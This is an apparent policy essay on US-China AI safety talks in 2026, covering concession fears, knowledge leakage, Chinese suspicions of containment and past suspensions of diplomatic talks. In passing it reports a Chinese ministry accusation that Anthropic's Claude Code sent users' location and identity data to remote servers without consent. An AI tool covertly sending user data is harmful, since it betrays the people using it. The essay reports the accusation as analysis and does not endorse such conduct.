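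The precedents are weaker evidence than they seem. China joined the WTO in 2001 as a developing country, a status that can bring longer deadlines and lighter obligations, so the comparison has some merit. But regret over the terms does not prove that Chinese negotiators won them by pleading weakness. American negotiators may have accepted terms that looked good at the time and misjudged how fast China would grow.

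The 2015 cyber agreement set the same duties for both countries, so China did not get easier terms. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, quotes its pledge that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge its intentions. Gallagher also listed it among the failures of engagement. The agreement supports the fear that Beijing will break its promises more than the fear that it will negotiate easier ones.

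An AI incident channel could fail in the same way. If officials had to report only incidents they considered "major", a government that wanted to stay silent could say it had judged the incident minor. Kimmel warns that even shared words can mislead. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

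McGuire's argument also conflicts with the handicap argument. He thinks Beijing would negotiate more seriously, and with less leverage, if it were further behind, while the handicap argument holds that being behind helps Beijing. Both could be true at different times, since a rival gets generous terms only while it seems too weak to be a threat. American officials who describe AI as a race that China might win in a matter of months seem unlikely to offer it generous terms because it is behind.

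Chinese officials have a similar fear. Sullivan said they naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a "trap". Because both governments are wary of unequal limits, they may be more likely to reach no agreement than one that favours either side.

Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who was in Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that the administration should approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations" based on American interests, but he did not say it should stay away. His doubts about Beijing's professed lack of interest in advanced AI are a reason to check independently how far behind Chinese companies are before accepting any argument that depends on that gap.

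Kimmel proposes starting with topics where pleading weakness would gain little, such as terrorists using AI to build biological or chemical weapons. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics by their value and by the chance of progress. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, which were nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the results suggest that people who have dealt with Beijing as officials expect less from it.

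### Standing as a responsible power

Kimmel also reports the hawkish argument that governments may want talks so they can look like a "responsible power" without doing anything. Some Democrats made a similar objection to the ceremony of Xi's state visit in September. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden's complaint that Trump was "rolling out the red carpet" for a leader who had broken nearly every trade promise. Republican Senator Steve Daines agreed that China would take the reception as a sign of respect, but thought this was good for a relationship he called "too big to fail".

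Neither senator was talking specifically about AI. Whether AI talks confer too much standing depends on who would think better of China because of them.

Talks might give the Chinese government more legitimacy with its own public, because meeting the United States as an equal on the most important new technology supports the government's claim to have made China a great power. This could matter a lot to Xi, but it is hard to see what the United States would lose by it.

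Other governments matter more, because they decide whose AI to buy and whose rules to support. But Beijing can win them over without American help. In November it hosted the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings, said members had reached a consensus on AI (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, 2026). On the day Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation on AI safety, Trump rejected global regulation of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's refusal probably did more to make Xi look responsible that day than anything the two had agreed. If Washington boycotted the talks as well, the contrast would be sharper.

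Hawks should worry most about how American allies react to the talks. Washington wants allies to give up sales to China, and a bill led by Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, would press them to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes such equipment. If American officials praise Beijing as a partner in AI safety, Dutch ministers could fairly ask why their companies should give up the business. That would be a loss for the United States. However, the Dutch already had a commercial reason to object, and there is no sign that the AI talks influenced them.

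Talks could also harm human rights. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, criticised Republicans for blocking, during Xi's visit, a resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad. If they did so to avoid embarrassing a guest, the visit did suppress some criticism. But few people would notice a meeting of officials about model testing, which is a much less prominent event than a state visit.

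Supporters of talks can answer that a reputation gives Beijing something to lose, since it would be embarrassed to ignore a warning about a dangerous model after telling the world it takes AI safety seriously. Gallagher, however, told the Bush Center that decades of reassuring Beijing had not reduced its aggressive behaviour. The spy balloon crisis of 2023 gives his view some support. The US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, evidently undeterred by the risk of looking irresponsible.

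Diplomatic standing may be one of the easier things for Washington to offer, since Beijing seems to value it and the United States gives up little by granting much of it. Hawks have a stronger case against granting it without getting something in return. Washington could, for instance, delay a joint ceremony until the two governments have published a definition of an AI incident.

### Using talks to delay

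Kimmel also describes the worry that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo that suits China in some areas. While talks continue, officials may hesitate to introduce a new export rule that could disrupt the talks, and politicians may delay domestic rules because an international agreement seems likely soon.

The harm from a delay depends on how effective the delayed measures would have been. McGuire thinks closing the gaps in the export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. If he is right, even a short delay is very harmful, but it matters much less if Chinese companies would have found other ways to get computing power.

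Congress's delay in passing a chip-tracking bill can be explained without assuming a concession to China. In March, a House committee voted 42–0 for a bill requiring a way to track where advanced chips are. When Xi arrived in September, the Senate's version was part of a defence bill that would not move until after the midterm elections. That timetable is enough to explain the delay, and most of the AI industry was also lobbying against the measure. An industry letter warned that the bill would undermine "American diplomatic engagement", but the companies meant foreign customers' trust in American products, not the AI talks.

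The November chip rule is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. But one rule can't prove that officials never held another back, because an outsider would rarely hear of a measure that was never issued.

Kimmel proposes leaving export controls in the economic channels where the two governments already discuss them. This is harder now that the AI dialogue runs through the trade consultations. Kimmel also points out that American officials may want to talk without acting just as much as Chinese officials do. If so, pressure from Beijing would only partly explain any delay.

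### Leaking know-how

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the May summit that he saw a "likelihood" that an AI channel would involve intellectual property theft. He doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought the two countries were competing more than cooperating.

Experts could give away secrets without meaning to. An American engineer might explain how testers tricked a model into revealing how to make a pathogen. A Chinese counterpart could use that method to test a Chinese model, but also to extract the same information from an American one. The risk is greater if one delegation consists of engineers and the other of diplomats, as Americans describe the Geneva talks, because the engineers have more to reveal and the diplomats can take notes while revealing little.

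Hawks have plenty of evidence that Chinese companies want American technology. At a hearing in April 2026, Moolenaar said that China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", as Quaggin reported. Distillation, which the White House complained about that month, requires only accounts on an American company's service. None of this theft depended on official talks, so ending the talks would not stop it.

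Singer would limit what experts could share. They could compare how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But they would not share the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He wants American officials to prepare with AI developers, who know best what would help a competitor, but to remember that the companies have their own interests. Developers can already be strict about sharing; Semafor noted that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

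Talks can also give Washington information. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told a San Francisco audience that dialogue was how Americans learned where Chinese AI was going and what had failed, Chow reported. She asked whether Washington really wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

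Hawks have their own reasons to value information about Chinese AI progress. In May 2025, Moolenaar and the senior Democrat on his committee wrote of a "strong national security need for better understanding" of that progress (House Select Committee on China, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025). They wanted an American government institute to do the work and did not ask for talks. But sources of information other than talks are becoming scarcer. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to Congress (Razdan, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, 2026).

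If American officials publicly make Chu's argument that talks help them find weaknesses to exploit, Beijing will send people who know less, and Washington will learn less. How much Washington learns depends on whether Chinese engineers attend, so who attends is worth negotiating before the meeting.

### Hawks who would talk anyway

Many of these critics would still attend talks. McGuire supports a dialogue that covers only safety and excludes export controls, as long as Washington tightens those controls at the same time. Singer, who is much more hopeful, also wants narrow talks that exclude chips. The two differ mainly on whether Beijing is already willing to discuss extreme risks seriously.

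The disagreement also crosses party lines. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May, James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details, and Blumenthal, also a Democrat, opposed them. In September, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. House Democrats also called for AI diplomacy that month, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

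Politicians can also favour both talks and strict chip controls. Kim, for example, is a sponsor of the Ricketts bill on chipmaking equipment. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in November that China's leaders do not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A politician who thinks this has no need to offer Beijing chips in return for joining talks.

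Whether Republicans or Democrats complain of concessions seems to depend partly on who is president. In 2023, Gallagher, a Republican, accused the Biden administration of conceding too much. Wyden, a Democrat, accused the Trump administration of "giving away the store" in 2026, though he was complaining about crops and minerals, not AI.

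## Why do Chinese analysts think Washington wants talks in order to manage competition?

Many Chinese analysts suspect that Washington wants AI talks so it can keep restricting China with less danger to itself. This is almost the reverse of American hawks' fear that Beijing will use the talks to win concessions. Some of the evidence comes from American officials, who under Biden described such contacts as part of "responsibly managing competition". When high-level meetings resumed in 2021, the White House said it wanted to "set terms for responsible management" of the relationship, not to have dialogue for its own sake, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

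An American official would probably take "managing competition" to mean that rivals should avoid a war neither wants. In Beijing it can sound as though Washington will decide which forms of competition are acceptable, and will count chip controls among them. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, gave the official version of this reading in March 2023. He said that what Washington called competition was really an attempt to contain and suppress China in all respects, and that talk of guardrails simply meant China should not respond when slandered or attacked (China Daily, 2023). Qin was talking about relations in general, eight months before Biden and Xi agreed to discuss AI.

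After the Beijing summit, three research assistants at Fudan University applied a milder version of this argument to AI in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They wrote that Washington wants to keep the AI competition "stable and manageable" so that it doesn't become an endless arms race that drains resources. They attributed this to Chinese strength, because cheap Chinese models are spreading around the world and export controls may push China to build its own chip supply chain sooner. If they are right, Washington wants talks partly because its other tools are getting weaker, which gives Beijing a reason to wait.

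But the analysts don't cite any American official who reasons this way, and Bessent gave the opposite explanation, in which China is the side that needs the talks. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails.

### Seat belts for speeding drivers

The suspicion is older than the AI talks. In military diplomacy, it often takes the form of an analogy in which giving a reckless driver a seat belt makes him drive faster. The analogy seems to come mostly from Americans describing what they hear from Chinese officers, but Qin made a similar point in public. He said that if the United States did not hit the brake and kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails could prevent derailing".

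Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden, describes the military argument in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025). American ships and aircraft operate close to the Chinese coast, and Chinese officers want them to stop. Washington has proposed rules for encounters between the two militaries and crisis communication channels. Campbell writes that the Chinese would see a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", because American forces could keep operating there and still get out of any trouble they caused.

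The two governments set up a leaders' hotline in 1998. Three years later, a Chinese jet collided with an American surveillance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. American officials tried to use the agreed channels but got no answer, and China held the crew for 11 days. Campbell thinks Beijing sees an advantage in this uncertainty because it makes American forces more nervous about operating near China.

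RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the 2020 edition of the Chinese military's *Science of Military Strategy*, which suggests that China should use unavoidable crises for political ends. An officer who followed this advice might think that answering the phone too quickly during a crisis would waste an opportunity. RSIS also suggests that Chinese leaders may see security talks as an unacceptable endorsement of American operations near their territory. American hawks have a similar worry, that talks lend legitimacy to Beijing.

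The seat-belt argument holds only under certain conditions. Suppose extra patrols near China are worth 5 to Washington, and the expected harm to Washington from accidents they might cause is 6 without a hotline and 3 with one. Washington then sends the patrols only if there is a hotline, for a net gain of 2. If the patrols themselves do Beijing 4 in harm and its share of the accidents adds another 3, the hotline leaves Beijing worse off by 7, even though it makes every patrol safer.

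Now suppose the patrols are worth 8 to Washington, so it would send them even without a hotline. The hotline then adds no patrols and makes accidents less harmful, which leaves Beijing better off. A Chinese official who rejects a safety channel on these grounds must therefore believe that fear of an accident is holding Washington back.

It is hard to believe that Washington wants AI talks so that it can safely keep restricting chip sales. Chip controls don't directly cause AI incidents, such as a model breaking into a bank, in the way that a patrol can cause a collision. Washington introduced its main controls in October 2022, thirteen months before Biden and Xi agreed to discuss AI, so it evidently didn't think it needed a safety channel before restricting China. The controls carry other risks, such as Chinese retaliation against American supply chains, but a channel for AI incidents would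 do little to reduce them.

The argument works better when the dangerous activity is American use of AI. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were growing anxious that Anthropic's Mythos could be used against their country. If an American agency were caught using such a model to enter a Chinese network, it could use the incident channel to call the intrusion an accident. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders already saw military hotlines as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the repercussions of a provocation. Beijing could use the same excuse. Either government would want to know what evidence the other must provide when it reports an accident, and whether a false report would carry any penalty.

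### AI safety as containment

The other Chinese suspicion is that Washington will use AI safety itself to hold China back. In July 2026, Xi said the world must keep AI under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, connects this warning to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Chinese officials fear that it will use AI safety in the same way. Xi's remarks make it China's official position that the danger from AI is real and that another country might exploit it.

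Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to the state broadcaster, made the accusation much more bluntly on 30 August, three weeks before the New York meeting. Bloomberg notes that the account often signals official thinking, though its posts are not government statements. Most of Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease") attacks the company. It repeats the Chinese industry ministry's accusation that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sent data about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. It then turns to the coming talks, in which control of the most advanced models was to be an important topic. According to the account, the Americans meant by "control" that China should accept an order that American companies had helped to define.

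The account set out two principles to settle before any substantive discussion:

- The two countries must separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and draw the line together. They could jointly test and limit capabilities that might do serious harm, but neither should interfere with normal research and business.
- Washington must show that rules apply to American companies too. Before asking China to restrict the release of models, it should investigate its own companies, make them disclose how they identify users, and have outsiders audit them.

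Beijing did not treat these as conditions for attending, though they sound like it. Its officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, and the announcements from that month's meetings mention no American investigation or audit. A person on the Chinese side later told Yuyuan Tantian that in September the two governments had mainly stated their attitudes and concerns, so Chinese officials could say that the "substantive" talks had not yet begun.

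Some of the evidence for the containment suspicion comes from people with no power to set American policy. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a September essay calling for an AI slowdown, also wanted Washington to keep slowing China's progress, partly through chip restrictions. He added that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper was right that Amodei combined safety with restrictions on China, but Trump opposed the kind of regulation that a slowdown would need.

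A remark by Bessent is stronger evidence, since he runs the talks. He said in May that the United States would put American best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan researchers took this as a sign that Washington wants to set global norms. The remark is hard to read any other way, although officials of most large countries would like the world to adopt their standards.

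Of the American proposals, McGuire's best fits the Chinese reading. It would limit the talks to safety while tightening export controls. Its supporters see this as prudent because it reduces the risk of a catastrophe without helping a rival, but a Chinese reader could reasonably describe it as managing competition on American terms. To that reader, the Commerce Department's new chip rule in November would look like the same policy in practice.

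### Do limits protect the leader?

Sullivan has said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a "trap." Consistent with this, some Chinese military strategists view arms control as a "struggle" in which strong countries protect their advantages. Campbell also reports a persistent fear in Beijing that agreements with Washington would make China's military inferiority permanent.

Whether an AI agreement would do this depends on what it limits. Suppose American models score 100 on some measure of ability and Chinese models score 90. If both governments agreed to stop at 105, American companies would reach the limit first and Chinese companies could catch up. A rule against publishing the weights of any model above 85 would instead favor the United States, because most of the leading American companies already keep their weights secret, while Chinese companies have won customers around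 the world by releasing theirs.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who had already objected to treating open-source models as a security threat, worries about the second kind of rule. In an interview that Fudan published, she said that more American pressure on Chinese models would backfire. She thinks Chinese companies are now trying to catch up with closed American models. Pressure would shift the contest to which country's open models the rest of the world builds on, and she thinks Washington fears that contest most.

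Both governments share Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, but they could still disagree about how to achieve it. Better testing before release would affect companies in both countries, while a ban on open weights would mainly affect Chinese ones.

### How widely do people in Beijing share these views?

Chinese officials have spoken more favourably about the dialogue than commentators have. On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also asked for "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and a central role for the United Nations, so the concern about who writes the rules remained.

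Speaking officially before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Qin, a former ambassador, had used the image of brakes in 2023 to tell the Americans to slow down, whereas Xie was asking both countries to make sure their cars were safe. The two men were discussing different subjects in different years, so the contrast doesn't prove that policy changed, but Xie's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety equipment only encourages the Americans to speed.

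Communist Party media have published both kinds of comment. In June, a *People's Daily* commentary opposed an "AI Iron Curtain" and said that competition and cooperation should coexist in AI, the South China Morning Post reported. Later that month, People's Daily Online (2026) accused some American institutions, companies and political figures of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. It did not accuse the Trump administration as a whole, perhaps to avoid disrupting the talks the presidents had just agreed to.

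The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a state think tank, so its essays are closer to the government than a professor's, but they are not policy. In May, its researchers argued that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules for AI. On this view, Beijing would be acting as a great power by attending talks, rather than doing Washington a favour.

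University scholars have more freedom to make detailed proposals. Cai said that cooperation should rest on three principles:

- *Reciprocity.* Both countries would share safety incidents, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes, and China would not simply join a system of reviews that the Americans had designed.
- *Limited scope.* The talks would deal with serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, AI systems that escape control, and threats to power grids and other critical infrastructure.
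- *Openness.* Developing countries would have a say, so that AI governance did not become a club for a few technological powers.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University shares some of the suspicion. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she wrote that Washington's approach to AI had shifted from governing innovation towards strategic competition. She blames the idea of an AI race for increasing mistrust and weakening incentives for safety. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed methods for assessing the risks.

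Retired officials are harder to classify. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who called in Munich for cooperation, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, no longer speak for the government but are unlikely to stray far from its policy in public. Cui told a defence forum in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

Some experts were more hostile after the Geneva talks. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said the Americans tended to weaponise AI to keep their advantage and suppress China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did not expect American hardliners to change. Even so, both thought China should keep talking. None of these officials or scholars argued that Beijing should boycott the dialogue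 because it served American interests.

Yuyuan Tantian itself was much friendlier after the September summit. On 1 October, in CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) ("Picking the 'low-hanging fruit' of China–US AI cooperation"), the account wrote that prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months. It gave more attention to misunderstandings than to bad faith. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The account also wrote that Americans tend to use "major risk" to mean a catastrophe for humanity, while Chinese officials think of concrete harms from systems already in use. It still warned that rules would not win wide acceptance if the Americans led the drafting without China. The change of tone within a month suggests that state media adjust their message to the diplomatic calendar, so neither article should be taken as Beijing's settled view.

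### Why the reading affects the price

If Chinese officials believe that talks mainly serve Washington, they will think it fair to ask for something in return. Suppose that Washington values the talks at 10, and that Beijing thinks they would leave it worse off by 2, because they would reveal its weaknesses and make American controls look more respectable. The equal split described earlier gives each government a net gain of 4, so Washington has to make concessions worth 6. If Beijing instead values the talks at 2, the concessions fall to 4. If it comes to believe that an AI accident could do great damage in China and values the talks at 6, they fall to 2.

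If Chinese officials believe that Washington wants talks in order to manage competition, they can also see their own demands as compensation for talks that Beijing expects to lose from. American officials who don't share that belief could see the same demands as extortion, and neither side would be lying.

Some Americans make it easier for Beijing to describe the talks as a favour. Former US officials told Chow that safety talks would offer insight into China's vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade sceptics at home, but a Chinese negotiator could quote them as proof that Washington should make concessions in return for talks. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, China would also have a strong argument that American companies are leading the world towards the danger. Someone who accepts this may think the Americans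 should bear most of the burden of making AI safe.

Most of the Chinese conditions, however, concern the talks themselves rather than side payments. Cai's principles and those of Yuyuan Tantian, for example, cover who defines a threat and whose companies must follow the rules. Accepting some of these conditions could reduce the side payment Washington has to make. Suppose that a jointly written definition of dangerous models raises the value of the talks to Beijing from 2 to 5 and lowers it for Washington from 10 to 9. Washington's side payment falls from 4 to 2, and each government ends up with 7 instead of 6, so Washington benefits from accepting a definition it likes slightly less.

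The Fudan researchers come closest to asking for a concession on another issue. They call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. But they explain why selling Nvidia's H200 to China might not prove American sincerity. Washington takes a share of the sales revenue and requires the chips to go through the United States for testing. The testing requirement has raised fears in China of tampering and hidden back doors. They argue that Beijing could see accepting these terms as recognising American authority over the supply chain. American negotiators might therefore consider the sales a generous offer while the Chinese see them as another attempt at control.

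### Is China more worried about AI than it was?

The argument that talks are a favour to Washington is weaker if Chinese concern about AI has grown, and Xi's own language is one sign that it has. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him calling that year for better measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The institute, an American group that wants international limits on AI, was looking for encouraging statements. But it quotes Xi directly, and he describes a risk that Chinese officials in Geneva had treated as academic.

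Actions that take money or effort are better evidence than speeches. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI, a research group that tracks AI safety in China, found that the number of papers published there each month on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia also found that regulators' focus had shifted from what AI systems could say toward what they could do. The growth in papers is impressive for ten months, though some of it may reflect growth in AI research as a whole. It measures the interests of researchers and their funders, and doesn't show what Xi would give up for a dialogue.

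Companies have changed less. Only five of China's ten leading developers of large models had published safety test results with any release in the previous year, though their leaders talk about safety more. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao sees the two countries converging on the importance of safety and mentions Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who have both spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need to test and release models responsibly.

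China's progress in AI may itself be a reason for concern. Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of AI governance, told Pekingnology that earlier industrial revolutions reached China only after their technologies had matured. China is among the leaders in AI and has to help work out how to proceed, so it can't wait to see which accidents happen elsewhere and then avoid them.

Fear of Mythos gives China a less clear reason to cooperate. A Chinese official who worries about a rogue AI system has a reason to work with Washington, but one who worries that Americans will use Mythos against China may prefer to spend on cyber defence or demand access to the model. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials were already asking why Anthropic would not let China use its systems for normal purposes.

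The American reply to the Chinese suspicion is that the talks protect both countries. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Bessent makes the same case by focusing on terrorists and criminals. The Fudan researchers accept it, writing that the two countries share a security interest in keeping such groups from using AI for attacks.

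This doesn't refute the view that Washington wants talks in order to manage competition, because Washington can want both to hold China back and to prevent a disaster. But it does weaken the case for demanding concessions from Washington in return for talks. The chip controls predate the talks and would probably continue without them, so if Beijing stayed away, it would face the same restrictions and have no channel for warnings. Xiao, who has taken part in unofficial talks with the Americans for years, told Yuyuan Tantian that an incident channel and measures against the misuse of AI both serve China's interests.

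## Has withholding risk talks ever won concessions?

The three clearest cases of one government withholding talks from another produced only one identifiable concession, a small one connected with drug enforcement. Washington withheld arms talks from Moscow in 1969, and Beijing suspended useful talks with Washington in 2022 and 2024. Beijing might also close an incident channel for a while, even if it agreed with Xiao that the channel serves China's interests.

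That doesn't make the other suspensions failures, because governments withhold talks for different purposes. One is to extract a concession in return for coming back. Another is to punish the other government for something it has done, in the hope that it won't do it again. A government may also want to show its own public, party or armed forces that it has reacted to an insult.

The terms on which a government suspends talks give some idea of its purpose. A government seeking a concession has to say what it wants, and the other side must still be able to grant it. A government punishing its rival does not have to set a condition, and can return when it thinks the punishment has lasted long enough. If the suspension is aimed at a domestic audience, the announcement matters more than the length of the break.

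### Nixon makes Moscow wait, 1969

In August 1968, Lyndon Johnson's administration was about to announce talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear missiles, but Johnson called off the announcement when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. On 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon succeeded him, the Soviet foreign ministry said it was ready to start the talks. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that Moscow was the more eager side and decided to make it wait.

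Nixon explained this policy to his senior officials in a letter dated 4 February, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's collection of diplomatic documents. He told them that Soviet leaders could not expect the benefits of cooperation on one issue while exploiting tension on another. Above all, he wanted Moscow, which armed North Vietnam, to help end the Vietnam War.

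On 14 April, Kissinger proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Cyrus Vance, a former deputy secretary of defence, travel to Moscow with authority to open the arms talks and, while there, also negotiate with a senior North Vietnamese representative. Dobrynin asked whether a Vietnam settlement was a condition for progress on other issues. According to his memoirs, Kissinger replied only that other talks would move faster once Vietnam was settled. Moscow never formally answered the proposal.

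Washington could not delay for long. By April, Secretary of State William Rogers was telling reporters that he saw no obstacle to starting soon, and many members of Congress wanted talks before both countries deployed new kinds of missiles. On 11 June, Rogers told Dobrynin that the United States was ready. Nixon had held out for nearly five months without getting any visible Soviet help on Vietnam.

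Moscow then took more than four months to reply. Dobrynin delivered its acceptance on 20 October, and the talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November. The delay suggests that Nixon had overestimated Soviet eagerness, although Soviet leaders were also dealing with armed clashes on the Chinese border that year.

Even if Moscow had been very eager for talks, it might have been unable to give Nixon what he wanted, because North Vietnam also received aid from China and could play its two patrons off against each other. A government that wants talks may still lack the power to meet the demand attached to them.

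The episode is also a weak test of firm threats, because Kissinger avoided saying outright that there would be no arms talks without progress on Vietnam. The new administration was still reviewing its negotiating position, so some of the delay would probably have happened anyway.

### The suspension after Pelosi's visit, 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, on regional commands, defence policy and safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation in four areas of law enforcement, including drugs.

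Washington evidently wanted the military talks more than Beijing did. The Pentagon said in May 2023 that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests to meet its senior defence officials. On climate, both countries had something to lose, and American officials responded that suspending those talks punished the whole world.

Beijing's suspension of the talks after Pelosi's visit looks like punishment, since the announcement didn't say what Washington could do to restore them and Pelosi could not undo her visit. Kimmel mentions the suspension alongside earlier Chinese pullbacks, after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. Each time, Beijing reacted to something that had already happened, without first threatening to leave unless Washington met a demand.

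Beijing also had an audience at home. Some Chinese nationalists had called for the military to turn Pelosi's plane back, and many people complained online when it landed safely. Cancelling meetings was an easy way to show anger, though the large military exercises around Taiwan that week were much more visible.

The suspension did little to change American policy on Taiwan. Within a month, the Biden administration approved another $1.1 billion in arms sales to the island. The suspension may have had more effect on visits. Kevin McCarthy, the next House speaker, had talked of going to Taiwan, but met its president in California in April 2023 instead. If Chinese pressure influenced that choice, the missiles China had fired over and around the island are a more likely cause than the cancelled meetings.

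Biden and Xi revived the climate talks in Bali in November 2022, after about three months, but the military talks remained suspended until the two leaders met at Woodside a year later. Defence policy officials met in January 2024 and maritime safety officials in April, but the theatre commanders did not speak until September 2024, twenty-five months after the suspension.

#### Two demands during the break

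While the military talks were suspended, Beijing pressed Washington to lift its sanctions on China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had been sanctioned in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. China refused to let Li meet the US defence secretary in Singapore in June 2023, citing the sanctions, but Washington kept them in place. Li then disappeared from public view, and Beijing removed him from office that October, which ended the dispute without a concession from either government.

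Beijing had more success in a dispute over a police laboratory. In 2020, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American goods to the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science by adding it to the Entity List over alleged human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials argued that Washington could not expect help against drugs while it blacklisted an institute that did drug enforcement work.

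In November 2023, the United States took the institute off the list. China resumed cooperation on drugs and promised to act against companies selling the ingredients for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. A State Department spokesman acknowledged the connection, saying the steps China was willing to take made the removal appropriate.

Washington had strong reasons to agree. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, and keeping the institute on a blacklist mattered much less to the US. But this was partly an ordinary trade, because China also promised to do something specific. Beijing's complaint about the institute was older than the suspension, so Beijing probably didn't stop cooperating in 2022 to win this concession. Once it had stopped, though, it could ask for something in return for starting again.

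Restoring the military talks did not settle how the two armed forces would communicate in an emergency. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to accelerate their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### The arms control suspension of July 2024

Chinese and American officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control consultations in years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it was putting off discussion of another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said Washington must respect China's core interests and create the conditions for dialogue.

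This was closer to an attempt to extract a concession than the 2022 suspension was, because Washington could stop selling arms. Washington also wanted the talks more than Beijing did. American officials had proposed ways to reduce nuclear risks and complained that China had not responded substantively.

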